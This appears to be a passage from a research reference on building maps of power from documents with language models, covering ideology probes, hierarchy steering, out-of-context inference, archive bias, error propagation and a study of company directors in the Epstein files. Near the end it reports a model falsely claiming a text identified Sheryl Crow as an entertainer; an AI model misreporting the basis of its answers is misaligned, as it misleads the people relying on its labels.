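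The model might simply have memorised published scores, since it could define DW-NOMINATE correctly and its training data therefore evidently contained the measure. So Wu and colleagues also asked which senator was more likely to support gun control, a subject with no such scale because the Senate seldom voted on it. The answers put Bernie Sanders, one of the most liberal senators overall, in the middle of the Democrats, which fits his caution about guns as a senator from a state with many hunters. They also helped predict which Republicans voted for a gun-safety law in 2022, after the model's training data ended. That test covered only 45 senators, but it is good evidence that the model had combined many reports about individual senators instead of copying a table.

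In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2024) asked models for numerical ideology scores instead of comparisons between pairs. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), GPT-4 put Sanders between −6 and −8. GPT-3.5's scores for senators correlated highly with scales based on votes and on campaign donations, although the researchers had started the project to prove to a colleague that the method was a terrible idea. The paper's opening lists both power and ideology among the terms that social scientists struggle to define, but the researchers measured only ideology.

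A senator's position on a scale from liberal to conservative doesn't measure their power. As majority leader, McConnell largely controlled which bills reached the Senate floor, so he could stop a bill that most senators wanted. This power came with the post, so a moderate majority leader would also have had it, while a senator with McConnell's opinions but not his post would not.

### Reading the numbers inside a model

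A model may store information that doesn't appear in its answers, so researchers also examine its internal calculations. As a model processes a word, it passes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, through a series of layers. A *linear probe* is a formula that predicts a label from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If a lawmaker's name produced the activations 1.2 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 0.5 and −0.2, the predicted score would be 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Researchers choose the weights using some of the lawmakers and test the probe on the rest. If it predicts their labels accurately, the activations must contain information about the label.

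*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) applied this method to three small models from 2023. The researchers asked each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians (the president and the members of Congress from 2019 to 2021). They then trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from other words, to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on votes. The best of the 1,024 probes on Llama 2 ranked the politicians much as their votes did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation was only about 0.15.

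Much of that 0.85 may come from differences between parties. If a probe separated two equally large parties perfectly but put the members of each in random order, its rank correlation would be 0.75. With the parties perfectly separated, reaching 0.85 would require a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. The probe probably picked up some differences within each party, but far fewer than a correlation of 0.85 suggests.

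Kim and colleagues also tested whether the probes had learned something more general than the scores of particular people. They asked the models to write in the name of each of 400 news outlets and applied the probes without retraining them. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' political slant. The researchers then pushed the models' activations along the direction the probes had found while the models wrote essays on subjects such as abortion and immigration. The essays became more liberal or more conservative, depending on which way the researchers pushed. The effect was clearest in Llama 2, where the strength of the push correlated at 0.61 with the slant of the essay. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone because it shows that the direction affects what the model writes.

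Models store much less about politicians who get less attention. Nourji (2026, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*) repeated the test with Llama 2 and two newer models, and added 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004.

| Probe's task | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| US Congress, 2003–2005 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
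| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| US Congress, 2019–2021, names only | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The probes worked almost as well on the older Congress as on the recent one, so the age of the European data does not explain the gap. Nourji suggests that English-language training text mentions members of the European Parliament less often than American lawmakers. The Parliament's many parties may matter too, since a probe that only separates two large camps would be less accurate there than in Congress.

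In the last row, the task was to write each lawmaker's name backwards, which has nothing to do with politics, but the model's activations still contained a good deal of information about how that person votes. A name can therefore bring up political associations that the task does not need, which is how a memory shortcut could affect the labels in an extracted map. But Nourji points out that a probe shows only that information is available, and a model may not use it when it answers.

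A newer probe for Llama 3.1, described in *The Neutral Mask* (2026), uses 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, it scores the Republican tweet as more Republican 93.5% of the time. But this probe measures activations while the model reads a tweet, so it may respond to partisan wording rather than to any knowledge of the person who wrote it.

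### Hierarchies of places and professions

A chain of command is a hierarchy, unlike a scale from left to right. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of hierarchy in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, where a *child* belongs to a *parent*. For example, Osaka belongs to Japan, Japan to Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia to Asia.

Given the words "Osaka is part of", a model has to get from its activations for "Osaka" to those for "Japan". Sakata and colleagues approximated this step with a linear transformation, which multiplies the activations by a table of numbers and adds a constant. By running the transformation backwards, they found a direction in the activations for each parent, such as "part of Japan". They then used these directions in two tests. In the first, they checked whether the direction that best matched a child's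 activations belonged to its true parent. In the second, they tried to change the model's answer. For Paris, for example, they would subtract the direction for "part of France", add the one for "part of Germany", and check whether the model now considered Germany more probable than France. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Hierarchy | Correct parent found | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
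| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| Persons | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Living things | 72% | 57% |

The intervention changed the model's answer for Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player, but failed to change its answer for LeBron James from basketball player to tennis player. On a common set of examples, it worked for 69% of people in the smallest model but only 25% in the largest, Qwen3 14B. Directions learned from one hierarchy could often identify parents in another, but they seldom changed the model's answers there. All these figures cover only facts that the models had already gotten right in a multiple-choice test, so they don't measure how much the models know.

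The hierarchies labelled "persons" and "organisations" could mislead someone interested in power, because they record categories rather than authority. The first contains chains such as Lionel Messi, soccer player, athlete, and the second places the New York Times Company under media companies. Each entry also has exactly one parent, so these hierarchies can't represent a minister who depends on a prime minister, a party and a rich donor at once. Sakata and colleagues have shown that models store some hierarchies in a form that researchers can read and alter. The same method might work for "appointed by" or "reports to", but they did not try it.

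### A fact that no document states

Probes don't show how a model acquired the information it stores. The most relevant experiment on this question is *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024), which tested whether a model could put together hints scattered across its training documents. The concern behind it was that a developer could delete every document that states a dangerous fact but might still leave hints in the others.

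The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places with meaningless names. One statement put "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney. The place was Paris, but none of the statements said so. One exact distance puts the place somewhere on a circle around Sydney, a second distance, from another city, leaves at most two points, and a third usually identifies the location. To make the task harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden place and added small errors to the distances. In all, they trained the model on 25,225 statements about five hidden cities.

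The researchers then asked the model which city each name stood for, without showing it any of the statements. It answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also combine the answer with what it already knew. When they asked which food people commonly eat in City 50337 and offered foods from neighbouring countries as wrong answers, it gave the right one a probability of 57%. For comparison, they put up to 200 statements in the question instead of training the model on them, and it essentially failed. The trained model had therefore probably worked out the cities during training, before anyone asked about them.

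Another task required the model to combine many pieces of weak evidence. The researchers trained it on the results of individual coin flips and tested whether it could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Doing this with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The model's probabilities were seldom accurate, but they pointed to the right coin in 22 of 24 training runs. GPT-3.5 did poorly when it had to work out which two mathematical functions had produced a set of numbers and the data didn't name the functions.

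This bears on power because a hidden owner or patron may also leave traces in many documents without being openly identified in any of them. If a model can assemble such traces, it might still learn who secretly owns a company after every article naming the owner is deleted from its training data. But the experiment's data was much tidier than any news archive. The statements were all relevant, used a fixed label for each hidden city, and were geometrically consistent. A minister's secret patron might leave half a dozen hints among millions of articles, and most of those hints would fit several explanations. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could piece together hidden facts in this way in situations that matter for safety.

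Models have become much more capable since then, and GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks both attempted. The experiment also did not let the models reason in writing before answering, whereas users normally let current models do so.

A later experiment had mixed results. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put examples of one chatbot's behaviour into a conversation, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked for the chatbot's name. GPT-4o reliably identified only Pangolin, and seeing examples of Axolotl's style made it less likely to give the name Axolotl. It was better at describing the behaviour than at linking it to a name, and identifying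 a hidden patron requires the name.

### Inventing people's friends

A model can also produce a network of people it has stored nothing about, by guessing from what similar people tend to do. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) compared such guesses with a survey. The researchers described each of 100 respondents to an American election study by age, gender, race, education, religion, state and 2020 vote. They then prompted five models to play each person in turn and choose friends from the other 99. They varied the instructions and repeated the procedure to produce 1,000 networks.

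The researchers first checked whether the models' invented friendship networks had a realistic shape. They used 57 real friendship networks to set normal ranges for five properties, such as the average number of friends and how often two friends of the same person are friends with each other. Only 33.2% of the invented networks fell within all five ranges, and the rate depended heavily on how the model was asked. When it judged one possible friend at a time, 2% of the networks passed, compared with 80% when it chose from lists of 50. Mistral 7B made almost everyone friends with everyone else when it judged people one at a time, and none of its networks passed.

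Networks with a realistic shape could still give individual people unrealistic friends. The survey had asked respondents how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Three of the models gave people too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. Llama 3.1 70B was the worst of the three, with some errors of more than a point. The other two models mainly gave people too few Republican friends. Larger models were not consistently better. Two networks from the same model could differ by about a point in the friends they gave to the same person, even when both had the same overall tendency for people to befriend others who voted as they did.

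The comparison with the survey is rough. To put the invented friendships on the survey's scale, Tonin and colleagues divided the scale into equal fifths, so that "all" meant more than 80%, but respondents may have understood the words differently. The survey also included relatives, whom people do not choose. Still, some models made the parties look much more separate than respondents reported, as one would expect if the models relied on stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

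Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 3,880 Czech survey respondents. The models estimated how likely each person was to vote in the 2021 parliamentary election and, if they voted, how likely they were to choose each party. Someone with an 80% chance of voting and a 50% chance of then choosing the party ANO added 0.4 votes to ANO's total.

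The totals came close to the official result. The models' training data ran to 2023 or later and may have included that result, so the researchers asked about it separately to check how much the models had already learned. The individual estimates could be absurd. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the newer models, gave 61% of respondents no chance of having voted. Neruda and colleagues do not assume the estimates are right for any one person.

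This may be good enough for an election. But a power structure consists of ties between particular people, and a false tie between a minister and a banker doesn't cancel out a true one that the model missed. If a model invents a plausible circle of associates for an obscure official, this shows only that it has learned what such circles usually look like.

### Testing for knowledge of control

A search found no direct test of whether language models represent who controls whom among real people, though one may exist. The nearest studies concern power within a text or an experiment. *The Shape of Power* (2026) compares how models and human annotators label dialogues. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the annotators about the difference in power between speakers in French dialogues was only 0.32 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.34 for GPT-5.1. For the speakers' gender, it was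 0.86 and 0.98 respectively. The comparison tests how models read a dialogue rather than what they already know. Part of the disagreement may also come from the task itself, since people who labelled power in the Enron e-mails disagreed with one another too.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on deference between models. When the researchers gave one model better credentials than another, deference differed by only 6% between the two, which could easily be chance. When they stated whose judgment took precedence, the difference was 35%. Models seem to respond much more to authority stated in their instructions than to authority they have to infer from signs of status. However, a model might recognise a person's informal power without deferring to it.

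A direct test would need reliable information about who controls whom. For formal power, constitutions and company statutes provide this by setting out who can appoint or dismiss whom. Researchers could give a model pairs of officials and ask which one can remove the other. They should include pairs in which the more famous person has less power, because a model that had only learned who is famous would get those wrong. They could then look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to "can dismiss" and check whether altering it changes the answers, as Sakata and colleagues did for places.

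A model's knowledge of informal power is harder to test, because there is usually no reliable record of who holds it. The best test cases may be those in which a trial or a leak later revealed who had been giving the orders. If the model's training data ended before the revelation, the model could not have learned the answer from reports of it. Researchers would also have to count how often the model named a secret patron for officials who had none, because otherwise a model that named one for every official would pass.

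## How errors enter an inferred map and what they do to it

An inferred map can include only what someone wrote down and someone else kept, so errors can enter before a program processes the text. The program may then misread the text, and both kinds of error affect the result of any calculation on the finished network.

### The archive of one court

The Amarna letters come from the court archive of the Egyptian pharaohs Amenhotep III and Akhenaten, who ruled in the 14th century BCE. Of the 382 clay tablets found at Tell el-Amarna in 1887, 349 are letters. Some are from the kings of other great powers, such as Babylon and Hatti. Many are from small rulers in the Levant who owed the pharaoh obedience and wanted something from him, often troops.

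*Text Messages, Tablets, and Social Networks* (Hariss-Cline and Cline, 2015) analyzed the letters as a social network and described it as a "small world", in which people form tight clusters but are only a few steps from one another. *Love, War, and Diplomacy* (2026), a review in the magazine Ancient Egypt of Eric Cline's later book on the letters, puts the network at 246 people and 464 connections. Clustering measures how often two people tied to the same third person are also tied to each other. The 2015 study reported clustering 48.75 times as high as in a random network and identified Rib-Hadda, the ruler of Byblos, as the network's chief broker.

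*uššira piṭāti* ("Send the archers!", Rib-Hadda's constant request), an unsigned working draft with public code, tested these findings by building two networks. The first links two people if one wrote to the other. It contains no triangles, because everyone wrote to Egypt and almost no one wrote to anyone else. The second links two people if a letter mentions them together. This network, with 244 people, closely matches the published one. Its clustering score is 0.409, compared with 0.391.

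Co-mentions produce much of this clustering automatically. A letter that names five people creates ten ties, one between each pair, even if some of them never met. A fair comparison therefore needs random networks that also group people into letters. Clustering was only about 1.6 times as high as in those networks, but 16.5 times as high as in the simplest kind of random network. The network is still a small world, but most of the reported effect came from the choice of comparison.

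Viale (2026), in a review of Cline's book, objects more broadly that the surviving sources are always incomplete and reflect where they come from, so an Egyptian archive will always have the pharaohs at its centre. Cline found that the Egyptian kings dominated only two of the network's ten clusters, which seems to contradict this, but the other clusters consist largely of people whom someone thought worth mentioning to Egypt. A ruler who was very important to his neighbours but did not concern the pharaoh would hardly appear.

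Rib-Hadda, by contrast, is central to the inferred network because he wrote more letters than anyone else in the archive and complained about many people in them. But the troops that he and other vassals begged for never came. He had little power over the pharaoh in Dahl's sense, because his letters did little to change what the pharaoh did.

The letters are also partisan. In *Distribution de l'information et stratégies relationnelles dans le corpus de correspondances amarniennes*, Dutrey (2021) studied how the distribution of information in 83 of them shapes the network around the Egyptian king, and found that relations in the Levant became polarised between Rib-Hadda and a local warlord, Abdi-Aširta. A program could record every accusation in this quarrel correctly and still reproduce one side's propaganda. According to *The Amarna Letters* (2025), professional scribes composed the letters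 and used wordplay and other rhetorical techniques to make them persuasive. The archive holds mostly one side of the correspondence, according to History Today's *'Love, War, and Diplomacy' by Eric H. Cline review*, so there is little to check the letters against.

### What archives lose

Archives also lose documents, and the losses are seldom random. In 1656 Polish partisans burned the town of Leszno, destroying the manuscripts of the theologian Jan Comenius and the town's records. Ryan and Ahnert (2021) use this case in *The Measure of the Archive* to show how one event can remove a whole circle of correspondents from the record.

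Record losses can also depend on wealth. The Economic History Society's *The Impact of Missing Data on Network Centrality Measures* describes a study of English wills, which richer people registered with one court and poorer people with another. If one court's records had burned, the network would be missing most of a social class. In Egypt, royal and high administrative records may have survived at 100 to 1,000 times the rate of records from common households, according to Jiménez-Puerto's *Towards a Relational Egyptology* (2026).

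A prominent person is better protected against such losses, because their letters also survive in other people's archives. Ryan and Ahnert note that John Thurloe, a powerful official in Oliver Cromwell's government, ranks highly on some measures even in studies that do not include his personal archive, because other people kept his letters. A secret patron lacks this protection, because both parties to a secret arrangement have reason to leave no letters. The ties that matter most to someone looking for hidden power are therefore among the most likely to be missing.

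### Filling silences from memory

A program must read the surviving text without adding anything to it. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested whether language models do this. They took 995 of the people whose English Wikipedia articles had the most views over the previous year and matched each with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and one unrelated name.

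The researchers then wrote short texts about ordinary people and inserted each name in turn. Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others left out occupation, age and country, mentioning only a detail such as joining a choir. The models had to label these attributes from the text alone and answer "cannot determine" if the text did not supply them. Since every name appeared in the same texts, any difference in the labels had to come from the name.

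Wang and Song gave 121,594 different prompts to each of three models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the main test, none of them ever chose a remembered label when the text contradicted it. When the text didn't give a person's occupation, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always correctly answered "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna filled some of these gaps from memory. It gave a celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text used the celebrity's name than when it used an unrelated name. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country.

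Checking the labels against the facts would not reveal this. GPT-5.6 Luna gave famous names 359 labels that the texts did not support, and 354 of them (98.6%) matched the celebrity's entry in Wikidata. A researcher who used Wikidata as the answer key would have judged the model almost perfect. Human checkers may also miss the problem if they recognise the name and remember the same facts.

A program that fills in facts from memory can damage a map even when the facts are true. Suppose an article from 1999 mentions Marek Zieliński, the fictional steel executive, without giving his job, and he was then a junior engineer. If the program fills in "chief executive", it gives him a job in 1999 that he only held later. Memory can also inflate the evidence for a tie. If a program adds a well-known alliance between two politicians to each of twenty articles that merely mention them both, the map will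 count the tie twenty times, as though twenty journalists had reported it.

Such errors would not affect everyone equally. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people who attracted steady attention over the year, but 7.3 for those whose articles had a single month of high traffic. It was 23.6 points for politicians. Wang and Song did not test ties between people, and their texts were much shorter than news articles, so their results are not enough to estimate how often a model invents a tie. They do suggest that any invented ties would more often involve people who are already famous.

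A warning meant to encourage care also made the labels less faithful to the text. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna that experts would check its labels, and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project, increased the effect on occupation by 8.7 points. Promising a bonus for every specific answer increased it by 12.4 points.

A person who controls a text can also plant information in it. In another experiment, the models rated job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10. Adding that an applicant had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the profile contained little else, but lowered it by 0.25 when the profile was detailed. These effects are small and hard to predict, but the meeting should not have affected the rating at all.

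Two remedies eliminated the memory shortcuts. The first reminded the models that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was somebody else. This reminder made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender, lowering its accuracy from 85.9% to 77.7% on texts that indicated gender. The second, name masking, replaced each name with a neutral label. Masking raised gender accuracy to 100% for all three models because they then relied on the pronouns.

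Masking works only if a program first finds every name, and it removes the information that entity linking needs. Because a map of power must include names, one compromise would be to link them first, replace them with "Person 1" and "Person 2" while the model extracts the relations, and restore them afterwards. Wang and Song did not test this, and a phrase like "the former chancellor" could still reveal who someone is.

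### Ties scattered through a long text

A model can also fail to use evidence in the text it is given. *Can an LLM Induce a Graph?* (Yousuf, Khatri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two collections of fictional intelligence reports for training analysts. Each person had a short paragraph, and some people were connected through shared activities or affiliations, but the text did not list these ties. Two annotators worked out the true network by hand. The researchers then mixed paragraphs about connected people with paragraphs about unconnected ones and asked five models to recover the ties.

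GPT-4o reported few false ties at any length, but missed many more true ties when the text exceeded about 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). Gemini 2's performance began to decline at about 2,500 tokens, and Mistral 7B's before 1,000. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not help. OpenAI's o1, a model built for reasoning, did worse than GPT-4o on texts longer than 2,000 tokens.

These models are now old, and current ones can probably handle much longer texts. But Zhu and colleagues still found the weakness in 2026 when they gave models whole web pages about officials' careers.

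Yousuf and colleagues summarised the errors in a score that penalises a missed tie twice as heavily as a false one. This weighting makes sense for an analyst who will investigate every lead. Someone deciding whom to accuse in public would want the opposite weighting, and so might prefer a different model.

Solovev and Lasser's program avoids long texts by processing one article at a time. When the evidence for a connection is split between articles, the connection can appear only as a chain of separate ties in the finished graph.

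### Chains of ties

In the earlier example, Anna Wiśniewska's brother chairs the bank that lends to Wistal. To trace the connection from the brother to Wistal, a program has to find both ties. If it finds 49% of true ties, about the recall of the Polish pipeline, and finds each one independently of the others, the probability that this chain survives whole is

0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24.

Adding the tie between Wiśniewska and the brother makes a chain of three, and a program that finds half of all ties will find all three about 12% of the time. It will therefore miss most indirect connections.

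Real errors are not independent, which makes some people's chains more likely to survive and others' less likely. If three articles each report a tie, and the program has a 49% chance of finding it in each, it will find the tie at least once with probability 1 − 0.51³, or 87%. A chain of two such ties survives 75% of the time. Famous people's ties tend to appear in many articles, so their chains are likely to survive. A chain through an obscure intermediary whose ties each appear in a single article has only a 24% chance of surviving, and investigators are often looking for such intermediaries.

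False ties also make longer chains less reliable. If 57% of the ties in a map are correct and the errors are independent, both ties in a chain of two are correct only about a third of the time. Mistaken identity can be worse, because a single error can create many false chains. Merging two people called Anna Wiśniewska would connect all of one woman's contacts to all of the other's through a single node, which would look like a broker.

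### What missing and false ties do to a ranking

The six-person network from the start of this reference shows how much one error can change a ranking. The network has eight ties. Anna leads a party, and Eva is the lawyer who connects the party to Farid's bank. The table gives each person's betweenness in the true network, in the true network without the tie between Anna and Eva, and in the true network with a false tie added between David and Farid.

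| Person | True network | One tie missed | One false tie added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Clara | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| David | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Eva | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Farid | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The missing tie makes Ben, an ordinary party worker, the most important broker, because every route from the party to Eva now runs through him. The false tie gives the party a second route to the bank, so Eva no longer stands out.

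Large networks usually have more alternative routes, so one error matters less. In *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors* (2013), Platig, Ott and Girvan simulated networks of 2,500 nodes, deleted some true ties, added false ones and recalculated each node's centrality. In networks where a few nodes had very many ties, the new scores still correlated closely with the true ones after they deleted more than half the ties.

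But the nodes in the top 10% changed substantially. The correlation probably stayed high because a few very large hubs kept their ranks, while the order below them became much less reliable. Someone using a map to choose 250 people to investigate depends on the top of the ranking, so a high overall correlation should not reassure them much.

The effect of false ties also depended on where they were added. When Platig and colleagues added them at random, nodes with few true ties tended to look more important than they were. When the false ties went mainly to nodes that already had many ties, adding more of them could even raise the correlation with the true scores. Errors that favour well-known people can therefore leave a ranking looking accurate while making it less useful for finding anyone else.

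Networks built from historical letters seem to hold up well when letters are missing. Ryan and Ahnert removed single letters, bound volumes, catalogues and whole years from three large collections, mostly from the 17th and 18th centuries. Most centrality measures changed little until 60% or more of the data was gone. One reason may be that many pairs exchanged a lot of letters, so a tie can survive the loss of most of them. Clustering, however, degraded throughout, which makes the claim that the Amarna network is a small world less secure, because that claim depends on clustering.

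These results are encouraging for historians who want to know whether a few lost boxes would overturn their findings. But Ryan and Ahnert could delete only letters that had survived, so they measured the effect of further losses and didn't show that the surviving letters represent the original correspondence.

The usual way of scoring such experiments also leaves out people who disappear from the network. *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017) compares rankings with Kendall's tau, which checks whether each pair of nodes is in the same order before and after the errors. Like earlier studies, it counts only nodes that appear in both networks, so losing a person can't directly lower the score, even if that person controlled everyone else in the network.

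### Looking for something rare

Suppose one person in 1,000 is a hidden controller, and a test identifies controllers from their position in a map. The test flags 95% of controllers (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). No test of this kind is known to be this accurate.

Among 100,000 people, there are 100 controllers, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 people. The share of flagged people who really are controllers is

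95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2%. The other 98% are innocent, though anyone told only that the test was "95% accurate" would probably assume the reverse.

| Method | Controllers flagged | Others flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 95% specific | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| One test, 99.9% specific | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Two independent tests, both 95% specific | 90 | 250 | 27% |

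A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. Two programs that read the same newspapers would share many errors, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence. Checking the map against bank records or sworn testimony would be a better second test.

It also helps to use documents to narrow the search first. If one in ten of the remaining people is a controller, about 68% of those the original test flags will be controllers. The same map can therefore be useful to an investigator who already has a case, but dangerous when used to search a whole population for suspects.

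### Checks that catch errors

The most useful safeguard is to record the sentence that supports each tie. *uššira piṭāti* quotes the source for each hand-coded accusation, so a reader can judge whether the wording is hostile. A model's own explanation can't replace the quotation, because it may misreport the text. For example, after reading that the singer Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her an entertainer and said the text identified her as one. A program can check that a quotation appears in the document, but somebody still has to judge whether it supports the tie, and even a quotation that does can't show whether Rib-Hadda was telling the truth.

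For that, researchers need evidence from outside the archive. Jiménez-Puerto recommends checking networks against independent sources and comparing them with random networks, and criticises a study of Egyptian provincial elites for omitting the random comparison. Bro used an independent source when comparing news ties with votes in Chile's congress. Secret control seldom produces a public outcome like a vote, so this check is weakest for accusations of secret control, which do the most harm when false.

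A program also needs a way to leave a question open. Wang and Song recommend defining accuracy in the instructions as faithfulness to the text, and never penalising "cannot determine". They also recommend including texts that name famous people but contain nothing relevant about them, because ordinary samples rarely include any. For important decisions about individuals, they suggest running the same text with and without names. Using the answer from the version without names whenever the two answers differed raised GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%, but doubled the number of queries.

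The map should distinguish an absent tie from an unknown one, but network diagrams usually leave both blank. *uššira piṭāti* examined 302 Amarna letters and found only two pairs of vassals who wrote to each other. This is little evidence of how often vassals corresponded, since there was no reason for the pharaoh's archive to hold their letters to one another.

Human reviewers can catch many of the remaining errors, especially if they first see the text without the names, so that they can't fill gaps from memory either. Reviewing the ties in a map can only reveal false ones, so to estimate how many true ties the program missed, reviewers have to read a sample of the original documents in full, including some from which it extracted nothing.

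## How such maps have been used in research, accountability and targeting

An error in an inferred map does more damage when the map names living people and others act on it. Economists, journalists and government contractors have built such maps from large collections of documents. Enough is public about some of these maps to examine how their makers inferred the ties and used them.

### Company directors in the Epstein files

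Between September 2025 and January 2026, the US Department of Justice released about 1.38 million e-mails, schedules, court filings and other documents on Jeffrey Epstein, an American financier and convicted sex offender. Gertsberg, Pagel and Volkova (2026) used them in *Him Too?* to study whether companies whose directors were in contact with Epstein had more misconduct. Appearing in these files is not evidence of wrongdoing, and many of the people named in them had no contact with Epstein.

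The researchers searched the 1,293,753 documents with readable text for the names of 92,698 people. All had been chief executives or directors of American public companies between 2006, when police first arrested Epstein, and 2019. A matching name might belong to someone else or come from a court filing or an attachment, so the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, read each document in which a name appeared. They asked it whether Epstein and the named person had communicated directly and whether the document recorded a meeting between them, and allowed it to answer "unsure".

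Direct communication meant that one person had sent a message and the other had received it, even as a copied recipient. Meetings counted only if they were explicitly arranged, confirmed or mentioned in the document. The researchers also dropped everyone with one of the 100 most common American surnames, because the documents seldom name a person's company and most e-mail addresses are blacked out.

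| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Chief executives and directors searched for | 92,698 |
| Name appears in at least one document | 13,450 |
| At least one e-mail records contact (common surnames removed) | 2,338 |
| Five or more documents record contact | 841 |

A map based on names alone would have included nearly six times as many people as the third row does. The main results depend on the 841 "frequent-contact" directors in the last row. Even this definition is fairly loose, because somebody whom Epstein copied on five messages and who never replied would qualify, and arranging a single lunch can take five emails. Only 743 directors had a documented meeting with Epstein.

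### Why one man makes a network dense

Gertsberg and colleagues also measured how much Epstein connected corporate America. They took 247 large companies that stayed in the S&P 500 stock index from 2006 to 2019 and first linked any two that shared a director or chief executive. This gave 1,518 ties, or 5% of all possible pairs. They then added links between any two companies that each had a director in contact with Epstein while on the board. The number of ties rose to 11,870, or 39% of all pairs, and the average distance between companies fell from 2.66 steps to 1.72.

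Most of this increase follows from the rule. If n companies each have a director who knew the same man, linking all of them to one another creates n(n − 1)/2 ties. For 149 companies, that is 11,026 ties, of which 674 already existed because the companies shared a director. The other 10,352 are new, although two directors who each wrote to Epstein may never have heard of each other. Drawing Epstein as a node would have added only 149 ties, and the map would have shown that the companies were connected only through him. Co-mentions inflated the clustering of the Amarna network in the same way.

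For comparison, the researchers applied a similar rule to universities. This time they ignored dates, so any contact with Epstein counted for every board a director sat on during the period. The Epstein ties made the network nearly 12 times as dense, compared with 5.7 times for shared attendance at Yale and 18.8 times for Harvard. The comparison is fair because the method is the same for all three, but it mostly shows that more of the companies had a director who had been in contact with Epstein than had one who went to Yale. It doesn't show that Epstein introduced these directors to one another, though his calendar and e-mails show that he made some introductions.

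### More contact, more misconduct

Gertsberg and colleagues measured misconduct using a commercial database of incidents, such as fraud, discrimination and safety failures, reported by the media, regulators and campaign groups. The average company had 2.77 incidents a year. They compared each company with itself in other years and found that an additional frequent-contact director was associated with 1.57 more incidents the following year, 0.85 of them about governance. Financial penalties and lawsuits, which depend less on media attention, also increased.

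The researchers then tested two explanations. Contact with Epstein might have given companies a more central place in the corporate network, or directors might have picked up a tolerance for misconduct from their peers. Becoming more central did not predict more incidents. However, companies had more incidents when they shared directors with other companies whose boards had Epstein contacts, even after the researchers controlled for the companies' own contacts with him. The researchers take this as evidence that permissive norms spread from board to board.

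This is possible, but companies that share directors may also resemble each other in ways the data do not capture. Contact with Epstein could also be a result of a company's trouble rather than its cause. The e-mails show people asking him for advice on lawsuits and damaged reputations, so a company already in trouble might have had more contact with him and then more incidents as the trouble continued.

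The researchers tried to rule out such explanations by looking at companies where a frequent-contact director died before the age of 75. Two to five years after the death, incidents involving employees were down by about 0.31 a year. Governance incidents hardly changed, although they made up more than half of the original association. Gertsberg and colleagues treat this test cautiously because there were few deaths. The association between contact and misconduct is well supported, but the explanation that bad norms spread through boards is still a hypothesis.

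To check the language model's work, they had a second model, DeepSeek-V4, classify the documents again, and the association with misconduct was positive in all four versions of the analysis and statistically significant in three. They also used the meetings listed in Epstein's calendar, which covers 62% of the days in the period and needed no language model to interpret, and found a similar result. The result was also similar when they put the people with common surnames back in.

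These checks support the statistical result much better than they support the list of 841 people. Errors that fall randomly across directors tend to weaken an association, so finding one despite them is reassuring. But the paper reports no hand-labelled sample of documents, so the list's precision and recall are unknown. The instructions also included each director's name, so the model could have relied on what it remembered about that person instead of the documents. Wang and Song did not test Claude Haiku 4.5 for this.

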